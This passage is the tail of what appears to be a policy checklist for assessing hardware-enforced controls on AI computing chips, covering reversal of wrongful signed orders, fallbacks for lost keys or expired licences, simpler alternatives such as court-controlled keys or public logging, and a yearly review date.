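- The worst thing a validly signed but wrongful order could do, how quickly the signers could reverse it, and what owners could still run in the meantime.
- A written answer to what happens after a refusal, a lost key or an expired licence, which the assessor has seen working on real chips.
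- A specific threat that a court-controlled key, public logging or voluntary attestation would not address. If the sponsors can't name one, they should use the simpler safeguard.
- A date for the next review. Heim and his co-authors recommend reviewing controls on computing at least once a year, because both the technology and the risks change quickly.
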